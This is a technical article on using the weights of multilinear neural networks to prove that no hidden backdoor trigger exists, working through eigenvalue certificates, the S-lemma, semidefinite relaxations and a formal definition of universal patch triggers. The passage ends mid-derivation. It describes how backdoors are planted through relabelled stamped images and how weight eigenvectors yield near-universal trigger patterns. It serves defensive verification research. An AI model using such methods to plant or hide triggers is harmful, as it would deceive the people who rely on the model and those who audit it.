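# Can the weights of a multilinear neural network prove that it has no hidden trigger?

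## Multilinear networks, backdoors and guarantees for every input

A neural network is a function whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, are set during training. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and returns another list, often one score for each class the image might belong to. In a multilinear network, the only nonlinear step is multiplication. The network forms weighted sums of its inputs, multiplies some of those sums together, and may repeat this several times. Its output is therefore a polynomial of its input, and anyone who has the weights can in principle work out the coefficients. The question is how much this helps an auditor prove claims about every input the network could receive, above all the claim that nobody has hidden a trigger in it.

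### What a test set cannot show

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a network, usually by tampering with the training data. The network works as it should on ordinary inputs, but gives the output the attacker wants when an input contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, planted a backdoor in a small multilinear network that reads house numbers from street photographs. They stamped a little black diamond in the upper right corner of 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as the digit 9. In 96% of cases, the stamp then made the network read an image as a 9. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 85% in training and 81% in testing, and comparing the network's outputs on clean images before and after the attack revealed hardly any change. The same comparison on stamped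 images showed the change plainly, but it requires knowing about the diamond.

An auditor without that knowledge can't rule out a hidden trigger by testing more inputs. There are about 10^2466 possible greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades, and the test set in this experiment held some 26,000 of them. Watching the network's internal activity as it runs has the same weakness, because the activity depends on the input. The tutorial book of CompInterp, a research project on multilinear networks, concludes that such methods can miss learned behaviour even when they cover the whole training set, and so cannot support guarantees about what a model has learned.

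The weights, however, contain the backdoor whether or not anyone triggers it. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the weights of tiny transformers (about 2,000 parameters each) and answer questions about anomalies in them. Its training included no backdoored networks, yet it detected 94% of those with the easiest type of backdoor, while also flagging 20% of clean networks. This is useful for deciding which networks to examine more closely, but the detection is statistical, so passing doesn't prove that a network is clean. A proof requires mathematical analysis of the function the network computes.

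### The bilinear layer

The basic building block is the bilinear layer. It multiplies the input vector x by two weight matrices, L and R, multiplies the two resulting vectors together entry by entry (written ⊙), and mixes the products with a third matrix, D:

f(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Take the smallest case worth looking at, with two inputs, one product and one output. Let L be the row (1, 2), let R be the row (3, −1), and let D be 1. Then

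f(x) = (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂²

and three coefficients describe what the layer does to every input there is.

We can read them off the weights with a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of L times the j-th entry of R. Its rows are (3, −1) and (6, −2). The entries −1 and 6 both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum, 5, affects the output. Replacing both with their average gives a symmetric matrix Q with rows (3, 2.5) and (2.5, −2), and f(x) = xᵀQx. This averaging is called symmetrisation, and Q is called the interaction matrix because each entry measures how strongly a pair of inputs interacts. Symmetrisation discards an antisymmetric remainder with rows (0, −3.5) and (3.5, 0), which contributes −3.5x₁x₂ + 3.5x₂x₁ = 0 to the output. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) gives the general argument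 that xᵀAx is zero for any antisymmetric matrix A because it equals its own negative.

This matters because very different weights can give the same function. Swapping L and R changes the table but doesn't change Q. Less obviously, a layer whose two products are the squares of 4x₁ + x₂ and −2x₁ + 3x₂ computes the same polynomial if D weights them by ¼ and −¼. An auditor comparing the raw weights of these layers would think they were unrelated, even though their interaction matrices are identical.

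A layer with several outputs has one interaction matrix for each, and stacking them gives a three-way array of coefficients, the weight tensor. Before symmetrisation its entries are

A_kij = Σ_h D_kh L_hi R_hj

where k runs over outputs, i and j over inputs, and h over the products in between. Weighted sums of outputs correspond to weighted sums of interaction matrices. So the difference between the scores for "9" and "4" has an interaction matrix too: subtract one from the other.

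Practical layers usually have biases, constants added to Lx and Rx before the multiplication. These need no new theory. Put a constant 1 at the front of the input, so that x becomes (1, x₁, x₂), and let the bias be the weight on that 1. With biases of 1 and −1 the small example becomes

(1 + x₁ + 2x₂)(−1 + 3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂² + 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1

and Q grows to three rows and three columns, with the linear and constant terms in its first row and column.

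### Linear in each copy, polynomial in the input

These functions are called multilinear even though they are not linear in x. If the two factors in the example take separate inputs, it becomes (x₁ + 2x₂)(3y₁ − y₂), which is linear in each input when the other is held fixed. The nonlinearity enters only when the network uses the same vector for both inputs. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) treats this copying as a separate operation called cloning, and everything after it is linear algebra on several copies of the input.

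Composing polynomials gives another polynomial, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) cites this as a main reason to build interpretable models from them. A polynomial's degree is the largest number of input entries multiplied together in one term. It doubles with each bilinear layer, reaching 2^L after L layers. Without a constant input, every term has degree exactly 2^L. Dooms and colleagues add a constant to allow terms of every lower degree as well, because real tasks often depend on them. In a three-layer digit classifier they trained, interactions with the constant made up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices. Those two layers therefore mostly passed on weighted sums of their inputs, and the network's higher-degree terms, which could go up to degree eight, were nearly unused.

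The whole polynomial is too large to write out. For a network of that depth, with 256 internal dimensions and a constant, the weight tensor has 257^8 entries for each output, roughly 2 × 10^19. Researchers instead store the small matrices of each layer, whose total size grows only linearly with depth, and look for calculations that never need the full tensor.

Symmetrisation also gets harder with depth. It removes all the redundancy in a single layer, because two such layers compute the same polynomial exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal. The same holds at any degree if one averages over every ordering of the input copies, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that this would require building the full tensor for a deep network. In practice they symmetrise each layer separately, which leaves some redundancy. For example, a two-layer network can compute x₁²x₂² by multiplying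 x₁² by x₂² or by squaring x₁x₂, and the tensors for these two methods differ even after each layer is symmetrised.

### The same exercise with a ReLU

Most textbook networks use a different nonlinearity, the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Applied to x₁ + 2x₂, it gives x₁ + 2x₂ on one side of a line in the plane and 0 on the other. A layer with many such units has many such lines, and each region between them has its own linear formula. Each unit is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving 0), so a layer of 256 units has up to 2^256 on-off patterns.

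*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) describes the difference between ReLU and bilinear layers in terms of a mask. A ReLU layer multiplies the output of a linear map by a mask of zeros and ones, and in general the mask for an input can only be found by running the layer on that input. A bilinear layer multiplies Lx and Rx entry by entry, so Lx acts as a kind of mask on Rx. This mask is a linear function of the input, so one formula describes the layer for every input.

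Verification programs for ReLU networks work by bounding the units or by splitting the problem into on and off cases. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) write in *Bilinear Decomposition* that the only way to compute a ReLU's output is to supply an input and see what happens, which makes guarantees notoriously hard. This is fair as a remark about reading weights by eye, but too strong as one about guarantees, because these programs exist. A multilinear network avoids the split into on and off cases, but whether its single formula is easier to bound depends on the formula's degree.

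### Three questions an auditor can ask

Write f for the network and S for the input set, the collection of inputs the guarantee is supposed to cover. Much of what an auditor might want comes down to one of these:

1. Does a feature ever exceed its threshold? A feature is a direction u in a layer's output that people read as the presence of something, and it activates when u·f(x) rises above some number τ. The auditor wants a proof that u·f(x) ≤ τ for every x in S.
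2. Does a margin ever change sign? The margin is the score of one class minus the score of another. If it stays positive throughout S, nothing in S can make the second class overtake the first.
3. Do two networks compute the same function? Here the auditor holds a network g that is already trusted and wants to know whether f(x) = g(x) on all of S.

Checking a threshold or a margin means finding the largest or smallest value of a polynomial on a set, while checking equality means comparing coefficients. Two polynomials that agree exactly on any ball, however small, agree everywhere, whereas two ReLU networks can agree exactly on one region and differ in the next. But polynomials that agree only approximately on a small ball can be far apart outside it, and two separately trained networks will only ever agree approximately.

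### What would count as an answer

All of these questions concern the worst case, which can be far from the average. If x₁ and x₂ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the polynomial 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂² has an average value of 1, but its value at (10, 10) is 600. A probability bound falls between an average and a worst-case guarantee. For example, one might show that at most one input in a million, drawn from a stated distribution, exceeds the threshold. That may be enough to protect against accidents, but an attacker who knows one of those rare inputs can use it deliberately.

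A verification method is sound if it never certifies something false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Testing a thousand random inputs and finding no violation is not a sound way to certify anything, though any violation it finds is real. A quick bound on the small polynomial is an example of a method that is sound but incomplete. Suppose the auditor wants to show that the polynomial stays below 5 whenever x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. Multiplying the lengths of the rows L and R, √5 and √10, gives an upper bound of about 7.07, which is correct but too large to prove the claim. The eigenvalues of Q give the exact maximum, about 4.04, so the claim is true even though the quick method can't establish it.

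One can prove the claim in a form that anybody can check by multiplying out:

5(x₁² + x₂²) − f(x) = 2(x₁ − 1.25x₂)² + 3.875x₂²

The right-hand side is never negative, so f(x) can't exceed 5(x₁² + x₂²), which is at most 5 on this set. An identity like this is a certificate, a computed object that proves a bound for every point of the input set. An auditor can check it without trusting whoever found it. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) similarly describe proofs about neural networks as sound computations of worst-case error, and treat the amount of computation required as the length of the proof. That amount determines whether the idea is practical for large networks, since an auditor can't use even a sound and complete method if it takes too long to run.

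These guarantees only make sense for a specified set of inputs. A comment under Riggs (2026), *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, gives the scaling rule for a bilinear layer without biases as Bilinear(ax) = a²·Bilinear(x), so doubling the input quadruples the output. The small polynomial, for example, is 6 at (1, 1), 24 at (2, 2) and 600 at (10, 10). If such an output is positive for any input, scaling up that input increases it without limit, so "this feature never activates" is false for any threshold unless the inputs are bounded. Adding biases doesn't solve the problem, because the quadratic terms dominate far from the origin.

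For images, a natural limit is a box, with every pixel between 0 and 1. For language it might be all token sequences up to some length, and for the inside of a network perhaps a ball of vectors of bounded length. A small ball around each clean photograph can leave out images with a black diamond in the corner, in which case a proof over that ball would not cover the attack that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues carried out. A much larger set includes inputs that no camera could produce, and the proof may fail because of one of them.

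### Where the hope comes from

Sharkey traces bilinear layers to work by Mnih and Hinton in 2007 and by Dauphin and colleagues in 2016, and notes that Shazeer found them competitive with standard layers in language models in 2020. Sharkey's 2023 note proposed using them for interpretability, out of worry that networks may represent exponentially many features, too many to list and inspect one at a time. In a bilinear layer, each output feature is a sum of pairwise interactions between input features, so one might hope to understand how the features are built without listing them. The note suggests that a formula for the whole model may allow "stronger claims about safety", for instance by letting people infer behaviour without running the model, but it proves no bound on any output.

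Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, broke interaction matrices from trained image classifiers into simpler parts, but warned that a full decomposition of this kind grows exponentially with the number of layers. The later paper by Pearce and colleagues used the weights to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the classifier. This is some evidence that the coefficients can be used to find ways to change an output, but an auditor needs a proof that no alteration of a given kind will succeed.

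The project page of CompInterp (2025) states that its architecture "enables mathematical guarantees". The guarantee that Dooms and colleagues prove is about compression. If the network is trimmed in the way they prescribe, the weight tensor changes by no more than a chosen fraction of its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They leave a bound on the resulting loss to future work. A small change in the tensor limits how much outputs can change on a bounded input set, but this limit may be very loose when the degree is high.

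Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explicitly raise backdoors in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (May 2026). They want measures of similarity that do not depend on a dataset, arguing that claims about robustness, "such as ruling out backdoors", are stronger when they cover the full distribution. Their own measure, tensor similarity, compares two networks' weight tensors without any data. It detected the change when the black diamond was introduced, but the experiment relied on having copies of the network from before the attack for comparison. In the accompanying post, they describe the measure as covering "ALL inputs", which is true in the sense that it averages over a bell curve extending to every possible input. However, that average can barely change even when the network's behavior changes drastically on a rare input. They also concede that the method shows where two networks differ but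 not what the difference is.

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (August 2026) counts only three substantive works on interpretability, and ranks it as the least developed use of tensor methods it covers apart from tokenisation.

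## One bilinear layer: exact bounds from eigenvalues

An auditor can answer the threshold question exactly for one bilinear layer and a ball of inputs, usually within seconds. The layer's output in any chosen direction is a quadratic polynomial, and the eigenvalues of its interaction matrix give the largest value it can reach in the ball. The question is much harder for a box of inputs.

### The largest value on a ball

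Choose a direction u in the layer's output, such as a feature or the margin between two classes. Its interaction matrix Q is a weighted sum over the layer's products, and the weights are the entries of w = Dᵀu. If l_h and r_h are the h-th rows of L and R, written as columns, then

u·f(x) = Σ_h w_h (l_h·x)(r_h·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = ½ Σ_h w_h (l_h r_hᵀ + r_h l_hᵀ)

An eigenvector of Q is a direction v that Q only stretches or flips, so that Qv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Because Q is symmetric, it has as many perpendicular eigenvectors as there are inputs, and all their eigenvalues are real. With eigenvectors of length 1, the output becomes a sum with no cross terms:

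xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λₙ(vₙ·x)²

The squares (vᵢ·x)² add up to |x|², the squared length of the input. The output is therefore |x|² times a weighted average of the eigenvalues. This average can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, and an input along the top eigenvector reaches it. So on a ball of radius R, the maximum output is R² times the largest eigenvalue, or zero (at x = 0) if no eigenvalue is positive.

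A feature is therefore non-positive on every input if and only if Q has no positive eigenvalue, so checking the eigenvalues is a sound and complete test.

Take the matrix Q with rows (1, 2) and (2, −2), which stands for x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − 2x₂². Its eigenvalues are 2 and −3. If the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the average output is the sum of the eigenvalues, −1, which might suggest a feature that is mostly off. But the output is 2R² at distance R along (2, 1)/√5, and it is positive in about 44% of all directions. The matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2) has eigenvalues −1 and −3, so its feature is silent everywhere, despite the positive entries off the diagonal. The proof fits on one line:

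−xᵀQx = (x₁ − x₂)² + x₁² + x₂²

With more inputs, the positive region can be far too small to find by sampling. Suppose a layer has 256 inputs, and Q has one eigenvalue of 1 and 255 eigenvalues of −1. The output is positive only when more than half of the input's squared length lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Fewer than one random direction in 10^39 meets that condition, but an eigendecomposition of Q finds this eigenvector directly.

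The calculation takes on the order of n³ steps for n inputs, so a few thousand inputs take seconds or minutes. To produce a certificate, the auditor picks a number c slightly above the computed eigenvalue, to allow for rounding, and factorises cI − Q, where I is the identity matrix. Anyone can then check the factorisation by multiplying it out.

If the layer has biases, the same criterion for silence on all inputs applies to the enlarged Q that includes the constant. But biases add a linear term to the polynomial, so the largest eigenvalue alone no longer gives the maximum on a ball.

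### Starting from a photograph

Total silence is rarely the right thing to ask of a classifier, since a digit reader whose score for "5" could never rise would be useless. A more practical claim is that no small change to a particular image switches the answer. Call the image x₀ and the change δ. Then

(x₀ + δ)ᵀQ(x₀ + δ) = x₀ᵀQx₀ + 2(Qx₀)·δ + δᵀQδ

and a linear term appears even in a layer without biases. Maximising a quadratic with a linear term over a ball is known as the trust region problem.

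Return to the first matrix and start at x₀ = (−1, 2), where the output is −15. How far can the input move before the output turns positive? A crude bound adds the worst case of the linear term to the worst case of the quadratic term, and it guarantees safety up to a distance of about 0.98. The exact answer is √3, about 1.73, and again a single identity proves it. Writing f for the output,

−f(x₀ + δ) = 2(3 − |δ|²) + (δ₁ − 2δ₂ − 3)²

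If |δ|² is at most 3, neither term on the right is negative, so f can't be positive.

The S-lemma guarantees that a proof of this form exists when there is only one quadratic constraint. If one quadratic is non-negative wherever a second one is, and the second is positive somewhere, then the first equals a non-negative multiple of the second plus a quadratic that is never negative. In the example the multiple is 2. The problem is tractable because the pairs of values that two quadratic forms (quadratics without linear or constant terms) take over all inputs fill a convex cone, even when neither form is convex. Dines proved this in 1941, and *Polyak's convexity theorem, Yuan's lemma and S-lemma* (Song and Xia, 2021) traces the S-lemma to that theorem.

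Finding the certificate only requires a search for the multiple, which is a single number. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (Hazan and Koren, 2014) does this by repeated halving, with one approximate eigenvalue calculation at each step. For an error of ε, the running time grows, up to logarithmic factors, like N/√ε, where N is the number of non-zero coefficients, which is about the same as for finding a top eigenvector. Earlier fast methods ran into numerical trouble when the linear term was nearly perpendicular to the most important eigenvectors (it is exactly perpendicular in the example above), and this algorithm is designed to avoid that. It is randomised and has a small chance of failing, so an auditor should check the multiple it finds with an exact factorisation.

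For a classifier with ten classes, finding the exact distance from an image to the nearest input with a different answer means solving nine such problems, one for each rival class. The guarantee covers changes in any direction up to a bounded length, but if that bound is small, a patch like the black diamond may exceed it.

### Boxes and binary inputs

For images, a box describes the allowed inputs better than a ball does. On the box where both inputs run from −1 to 1, the first matrix has a maximum of 3, at (1, 1). The smallest ball containing the box has R² = 2 and gives a bound of 4. This bound is sound but too large, because the maximum over the ball occurs at roughly (1.26, 0.63), outside the box. The gap can grow with the number of inputs, since the same box in n dimensions needs a ball with R² = n.

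No known algorithm finds the exact maximum on a box efficiently in every case. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, and researchers believe that none exist. One of these problems is max-cut, which asks how to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. *The positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem with rank constraint* (Briët, de Oliveira Filho and Vallentin, 2009) uses max-cut to explain why quadratics are hard to maximise over inputs of ±1. A bilinear layer can encode max-cut with one product for each edge, where both factors are xᵢ − xⱼ and i and j are the ends of the edge. With inputs of ±1 marking the two groups, each edge between groups adds 4 to the output and every other edge adds 0, so the largest output is four times the number of edges in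 the best cut. Allowing values between −1 and 1 doesn't change this maximum, because the polynomial is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner of the box.

Optimizing a quadratic over the intersection of a box and a ball is also NP-hard, as *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) notes. Both constraints apply to an attacker who can alter a photograph only slightly (the ball) and must keep every pixel in range (the box). An auditor can still get a sound bound by ignoring the box and solving the ball problem exactly, although that bound also allows for changes that would push pixels out of range.

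A common compromise for boxes is semidefinite relaxation. The polynomial xᵀQx depends on x only through the products xᵢxⱼ, which form a matrix X. The relaxation requires X to have no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1, but drops the requirement that its entries come from a single x. It maximises over a larger set than the original problem does, so its answer can be too high but never too low. Algorithms can compute this answer in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

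The same calculation produces a certificate. It looks for non-negative numbers dᵢ such that the diagonal matrix with these entries, minus Q, has no negative eigenvalue. On the box, xᵀQx is then at most d₁ + … + dₙ. For the first matrix the best choice is d = (3, 0), because

3x₁² − (x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − 2x₂²) = 2(x₁ − x₂)²

and this gives exactly the true maximum of 3. Three inputs are enough for the method to fall short. On the box, −(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) can't exceed 1, since among three signs at least two must agree. The relaxation gives 1.5.

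If Q has no negative eigenvalues, the relaxation's value is at most π/2 (about 1.57) times the true maximum. Briët and colleagues credit this ratio to Rietz and to Nesterov, and improve it slightly for any fixed number of inputs. Khot and Naor showed that, assuming the unique games conjecture, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio better than π/2 for matrices of every size. The conjecture is an unproven hypothesis about how hard it is to satisfy most of a system of equations.

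Margins usually have eigenvalues of both signs, which weakens the guarantee. For matrices with zeros on the diagonal, the worst ratio grows like the logarithm of the number of inputs, according to the survey *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (Khot and Naor, 2011). It grows because both factors of each product receive the same vector. If they received separate inputs of ±1, the ratio would always stay below 1.79. A non-zero diagonal can make the ratio arbitrarily large, because on inputs of ±1 it only adds a constant, which may cancel nearly all of the maximum.

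Linear terms can also loosen the relaxation's bound. *On the Ω(n) SDP relaxation gap for Submodular Box-Constrained Quadratic Programming* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies minimisation with each input between 0 and 1. With the signs flipped, its basic example is a feature of four inputs that never rises above zero. Even with the usual extra inequalities, such as xᵢxⱼ ≤ xᵢ, the relaxation only proves that the feature stays below about 0.018. Adding every valid inequality that leaves out the squares xᵢ² still leaves a gap of at least 0.01, and for n inputs, with coefficients no larger than 1, the gap can grow in proportion to n. A single inequality tailored to the example closes its gap, but Zhang and Wang prove that no fixed finite list of inequalities does so in every case.

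This result is striking because all the interactions between different inputs in these examples have the same sign, which puts them in a comparatively easy class. A polynomial-time approximation algorithm already exists for this class, although its worst-case running time grows roughly as n^13. If the linear coefficients in the flipped version are also non-negative, a suitable relaxation is exact.

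The relaxation is usually tighter on typical problems than on these constructions. *Extended Triangle Inequalities for Nonconvex Box-Constrained Quadratic Programming* (Anstreicher and Puges, 2025) reports that, with standard inequalities, it usually comes close to the true optimum on test problems or reaches it. Where a gap remained on problems with 5 to 10 inputs, the paper's new inequalities almost always closed it, but a small greyscale image has hundreds of inputs. *Tight semidefinite programming relaxations for sparse box-constrained quadratic programs* (2026) uses the fact that many quadratic problems have mostly zero coefficients. This is less promising for an ordinary image classifier, in which each row of L and R usually has nonzero weights across the whole image.

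### Several classes at once

To prove that one class beats all the others on a ball, the auditor can check each margin separately. Proving that a class never wins is harder, because the rival that beats it may change from one input to the next. Suppose the suspicious class is "9", and for each rival j, let Aⱼ be the interaction matrix for j's margin over "9". The auditor must prove that at every input x, at least one xᵀAⱼx is non-negative, so "9" is never strictly ahead of all its rivals.

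Yuan's lemma gives an exact test for two rivals. Every input has at least one non-negative margin if and only if some weighted average of A₁ and A₂ has no negative eigenvalue, so the search is again over a single number. With more rivals, such an average is still a valid proof. *An extension of Yuan's Lemma and its applications in optimization* (2017) gives an example with three matrices that add up to zero. The three margins also sum to zero, so they can't all be negative at once, but for every pair there is an input that makes both negative, so the proof needs all three matrices.

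But a proof of this kind may not exist. Consider three rivals with the margins

2x₁² − 4x₂², −x₁² + 6x₁x₂ − x₂², and −4x₁² − 6x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

At every nonzero input, at least one of these is positive, so "9" never wins. But the diagonal entries of each matrix sum to −2, as do those of any weighted average of the matrices. The eigenvalues have the same sum, so every average has a negative eigenvalue. The averaging test is therefore sound but incomplete once there are three rivals.

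It remains complete in some special cases. Song and Xia prove this for any number of forms in at least three inputs, provided that all of them are combinations of three forms and that some combination of those three is positive at every non-zero input. *A Tensor Analogy of Yuan's Theorem of the Alternative and Polynomial Optimization* (2014) describes another case, in which no matrix has a positive entry off the diagonal, possibly after a change of coordinates. Ordinary training does not push the nine margins of a digit classifier towards either condition.

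### What the eigenvectors of trained layers look like

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce et al., ICLR 2025) applies this decomposition to trained networks to understand them, not to certify them. Its main image classifier has a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear readout, so each class score is a quadratic polynomial of the pixels, and the decomposition describes it completely.

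On MNIST's handwritten digits, the leading positive eigenvector for a digit usually resembles one of its strokes or the whole digit. For "5", the first two respond to the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two respond to the curve at the bottom. Negative eigenvectors tend to mark evidence against the digit, such as an upward curve where a "5" should have a horizontal stroke. On Fashion-MNIST's clothing images, the leading eigenvectors detect edges, including the gap between trouser legs. Because each term squares v·x, an image and its negative produce the same response.

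All but a small fraction of the eigenvalues are close to zero. In their earlier workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy. The leading eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. When networks were trained without added noise, their eigenvectors put weight on outlying pixels near the edge of the image. This sign of overfitting was visible without running the network on any data.

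Pearce and colleagues ran a stronger test on a task with a known answer, Stephen Casper's public challenge to work out the rule behind a set of labels on MNIST images. An image was labeled "true" if it closely matched a particular picture of a "1", or that picture with black and white reversed. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector measured similarity to the target image. The reversed picture also counts because the response is squared, and a learned bias supplied the threshold. Their method didn't work on the challenge's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

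They also used the eigenvectors to attack a digit classifier. For a chosen eigenvector, they calculated a pattern of pixels that has a dot product of 1 with it and 0 with the other leading eigenvectors. Adding this pattern to images pushed the classifier towards the chosen digit and reduced its accuracy far more than adding the same pixels in random order. Because one pattern works on many images, it comes close to a universal trigger. The attack required no training and no runs of the network, and it worked on a network trained with noise. For a network trained without noise, they could build effective patterns using only edge pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of images.

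The language experiments study single layers inside larger models. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with about 33 million parameters on simple children's stories. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after a bilinear layer. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that break internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One output feature, which they call "not-good", responds to negations such as "not" and makes positive words more likely to come next. Its strongest interactions resemble an AND gate, since it needs both a negation and a negative sentiment. Its interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. By the argument for balls, an input of length R can't push the layer's output along this feature above 0.62R². This gives a numerical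 limit if something bounds R, as normalisation does in many transformers.

The two leading eigenvectors predicted how strongly "not-good" responded, with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where it was active. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit. But across many features in three models, one eigenvector achieved an average correlation of about 0.65, and two brought most features above 0.75. The result also depends on the autoencoder. In one model, training the autoencoder sixteen times longer raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's usual quality scores barely changed. These correlations cover only the inputs tested, so they don't bound how a feature responds to other inputs.

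In a comparison on the children's stories, a model with SwiGLU, a popular alternative to bilinear layers, reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training data, though the two did equally well when trained for the same time. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function that closes this kind of gap and keeps the readable structure of the weights. But the eigenvalue bound requires the output to be an exact quadratic, so applying it to such a layer would need further proof.

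### Dropping the small eigenvalues

If ten eigenvectors per digit preserve nearly all of the accuracy, it is tempting to analyse only those ten. Suppose we keep the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude, call the resulting matrix Q_k, and let ε be the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue we dropped. For every input,

|xᵀQx − xᵀQ_k x| ≤ ε|x|²

This follows from applying the same weighted average to the discarded terms. The bound is the best possible. An input along the eigenvector with the largest discarded eigenvalue reaches it, because the simplified matrix gives that input a score of zero.

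Test accuracy can't reveal this error. For example, a discarded eigenvalue of 0.05 might have a unit eigenvector that gives equal weight to 100 border pixels, all of them black in every test image. Dropping this term changes no prediction on the test set. But an image with those 100 pixels turned white has a dot product of 10 with the eigenvector, so the discarded term adds 0.05 × 100 = 5 to its score. If the margins on ordinary images are around 2, that is enough to change the answer, and an attacker would look for triggers of this kind.

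To use the simplified network in a proof, the auditor has to account for its error. If the truncation errors for two classes are ε_a and ε_b, the full network is guaranteed to rank the two classes in the same order as the simplified one wherever the simplified margin is larger than (ε_a + ε_b)|x|². This threshold grows with |x|², so the guarantee depends on which images it has to cover. An average MNIST digit is mostly black and has a squared length below 100, while an all-white image of the same size has a squared length of 784. A tail of eigenvalues that is small enough for a guarantee over ordinary digits may be too large for one over every possible image. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, shrinks this tail in the experiments of Pearce and colleagues. They suggest that one could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs by measuring the weights that an explanation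 leaves out, but they don't calculate any such bounds.

On a ball, the auditor doesn't need to truncate, because the full set of eigenvalues gives the exact answer. Truncation could help more on a box, where the positive eigenvalues cause the difficulty. If there are none, the polynomial is concave and standard methods maximise it efficiently. If there are only a few, the auditor can divide the range of v·x for each positive eigenvector v into short intervals. Within each interval, a straight line bounds (v·x)² from above, and the remaining problem is concave. With ten intervals per eigenvector, two positive eigenvalues give 100 concave problems, five give 100,000, and twenty give 10^20. With twenty, the auditor would have to drop most of the positive eigenvalues and increase the final bound by the largest dropped eigenvalue times the largest possible |x|².

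## Stating "no hidden trigger" so that it can be checked

An auditor needs a condition that separates a trigger from the ordinary features of a class. The simplest condition, that no input produces the answer "9", is too strict because every useful digit reader must give that answer for pictures of nines. Exempting those pictures would require a formula for "picture of a nine", and nobody has one that is better than the network itself.

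### Ordinary features that work like triggers

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. They didn't need to change the data to make a tennis ball act as a trigger, because adding one to a picture already pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards "tennis ball". They conclude that no defence can tell triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. The same limit applies to reading weights, because a photographer could have supplied the same pictures of cats in hats in good faith, and training on them would give the same network.

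Such natural triggers are common and can be small. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched 56 models downloaded from the internet and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard classifier give the same wrong answer on 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Retraining the models against these triggers removed them and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

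*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. In one clean model, a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco caused the model to classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The method finds the internal features that distinguish the two classes and compares them with the features that the patch changes. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. The method removed 78–100% of an existing scanner's false alarms, but the number of planted triggers missed rose by up to 30%.

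For a proof, it is better to define a trigger without regard to its origin, as Tao and colleagues do, because an attacker can exploit a natural trigger just as easily as a planted one. Their definition requires that a person would still see the original class in the changed picture. Nobody can write that judgement as a formula, so they limit the size of the change instead. Without a limit, there would be no hope of proving that a network has no trigger, because a large enough change can replace the object itself. Liu and colleagues note that a network will very likely, and correctly, answer "junco" when part of a junco photograph replaces 80% of a picture.

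A size limit isn't quite enough, because a few dark pixels across the top of a handwritten 4 can turn it into a real 9. But the same pixels can't turn every digit into a real 9, so a pattern that makes the network answer 9 for every digit is suspicious, whatever its origin.

### The definition, and what each term reveals

A universal patch trigger is defined for a given target class, a patch (a limited set of input entries), a set T of allowed patterns that are zero outside the patch, and a set X of clean inputs. It is a pattern t in T for which the network assigns x + t to the target class for every x in X. There is no such trigger if, for every t in T, there is at least one x in X for which the network does not assign x + t to the target class.

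In practice, a sticker covers the pixels beneath it instead of adding to them. The same formula describes this if x is the image with those pixels set to zero.

For one bilinear layer, let Q be the interaction matrix of the target's margin over a rival class, so that a positive value means the target is ahead. Then

(x + t)ᵀQ(x + t) = xᵀQx + 2xᵀQt + tᵀQt

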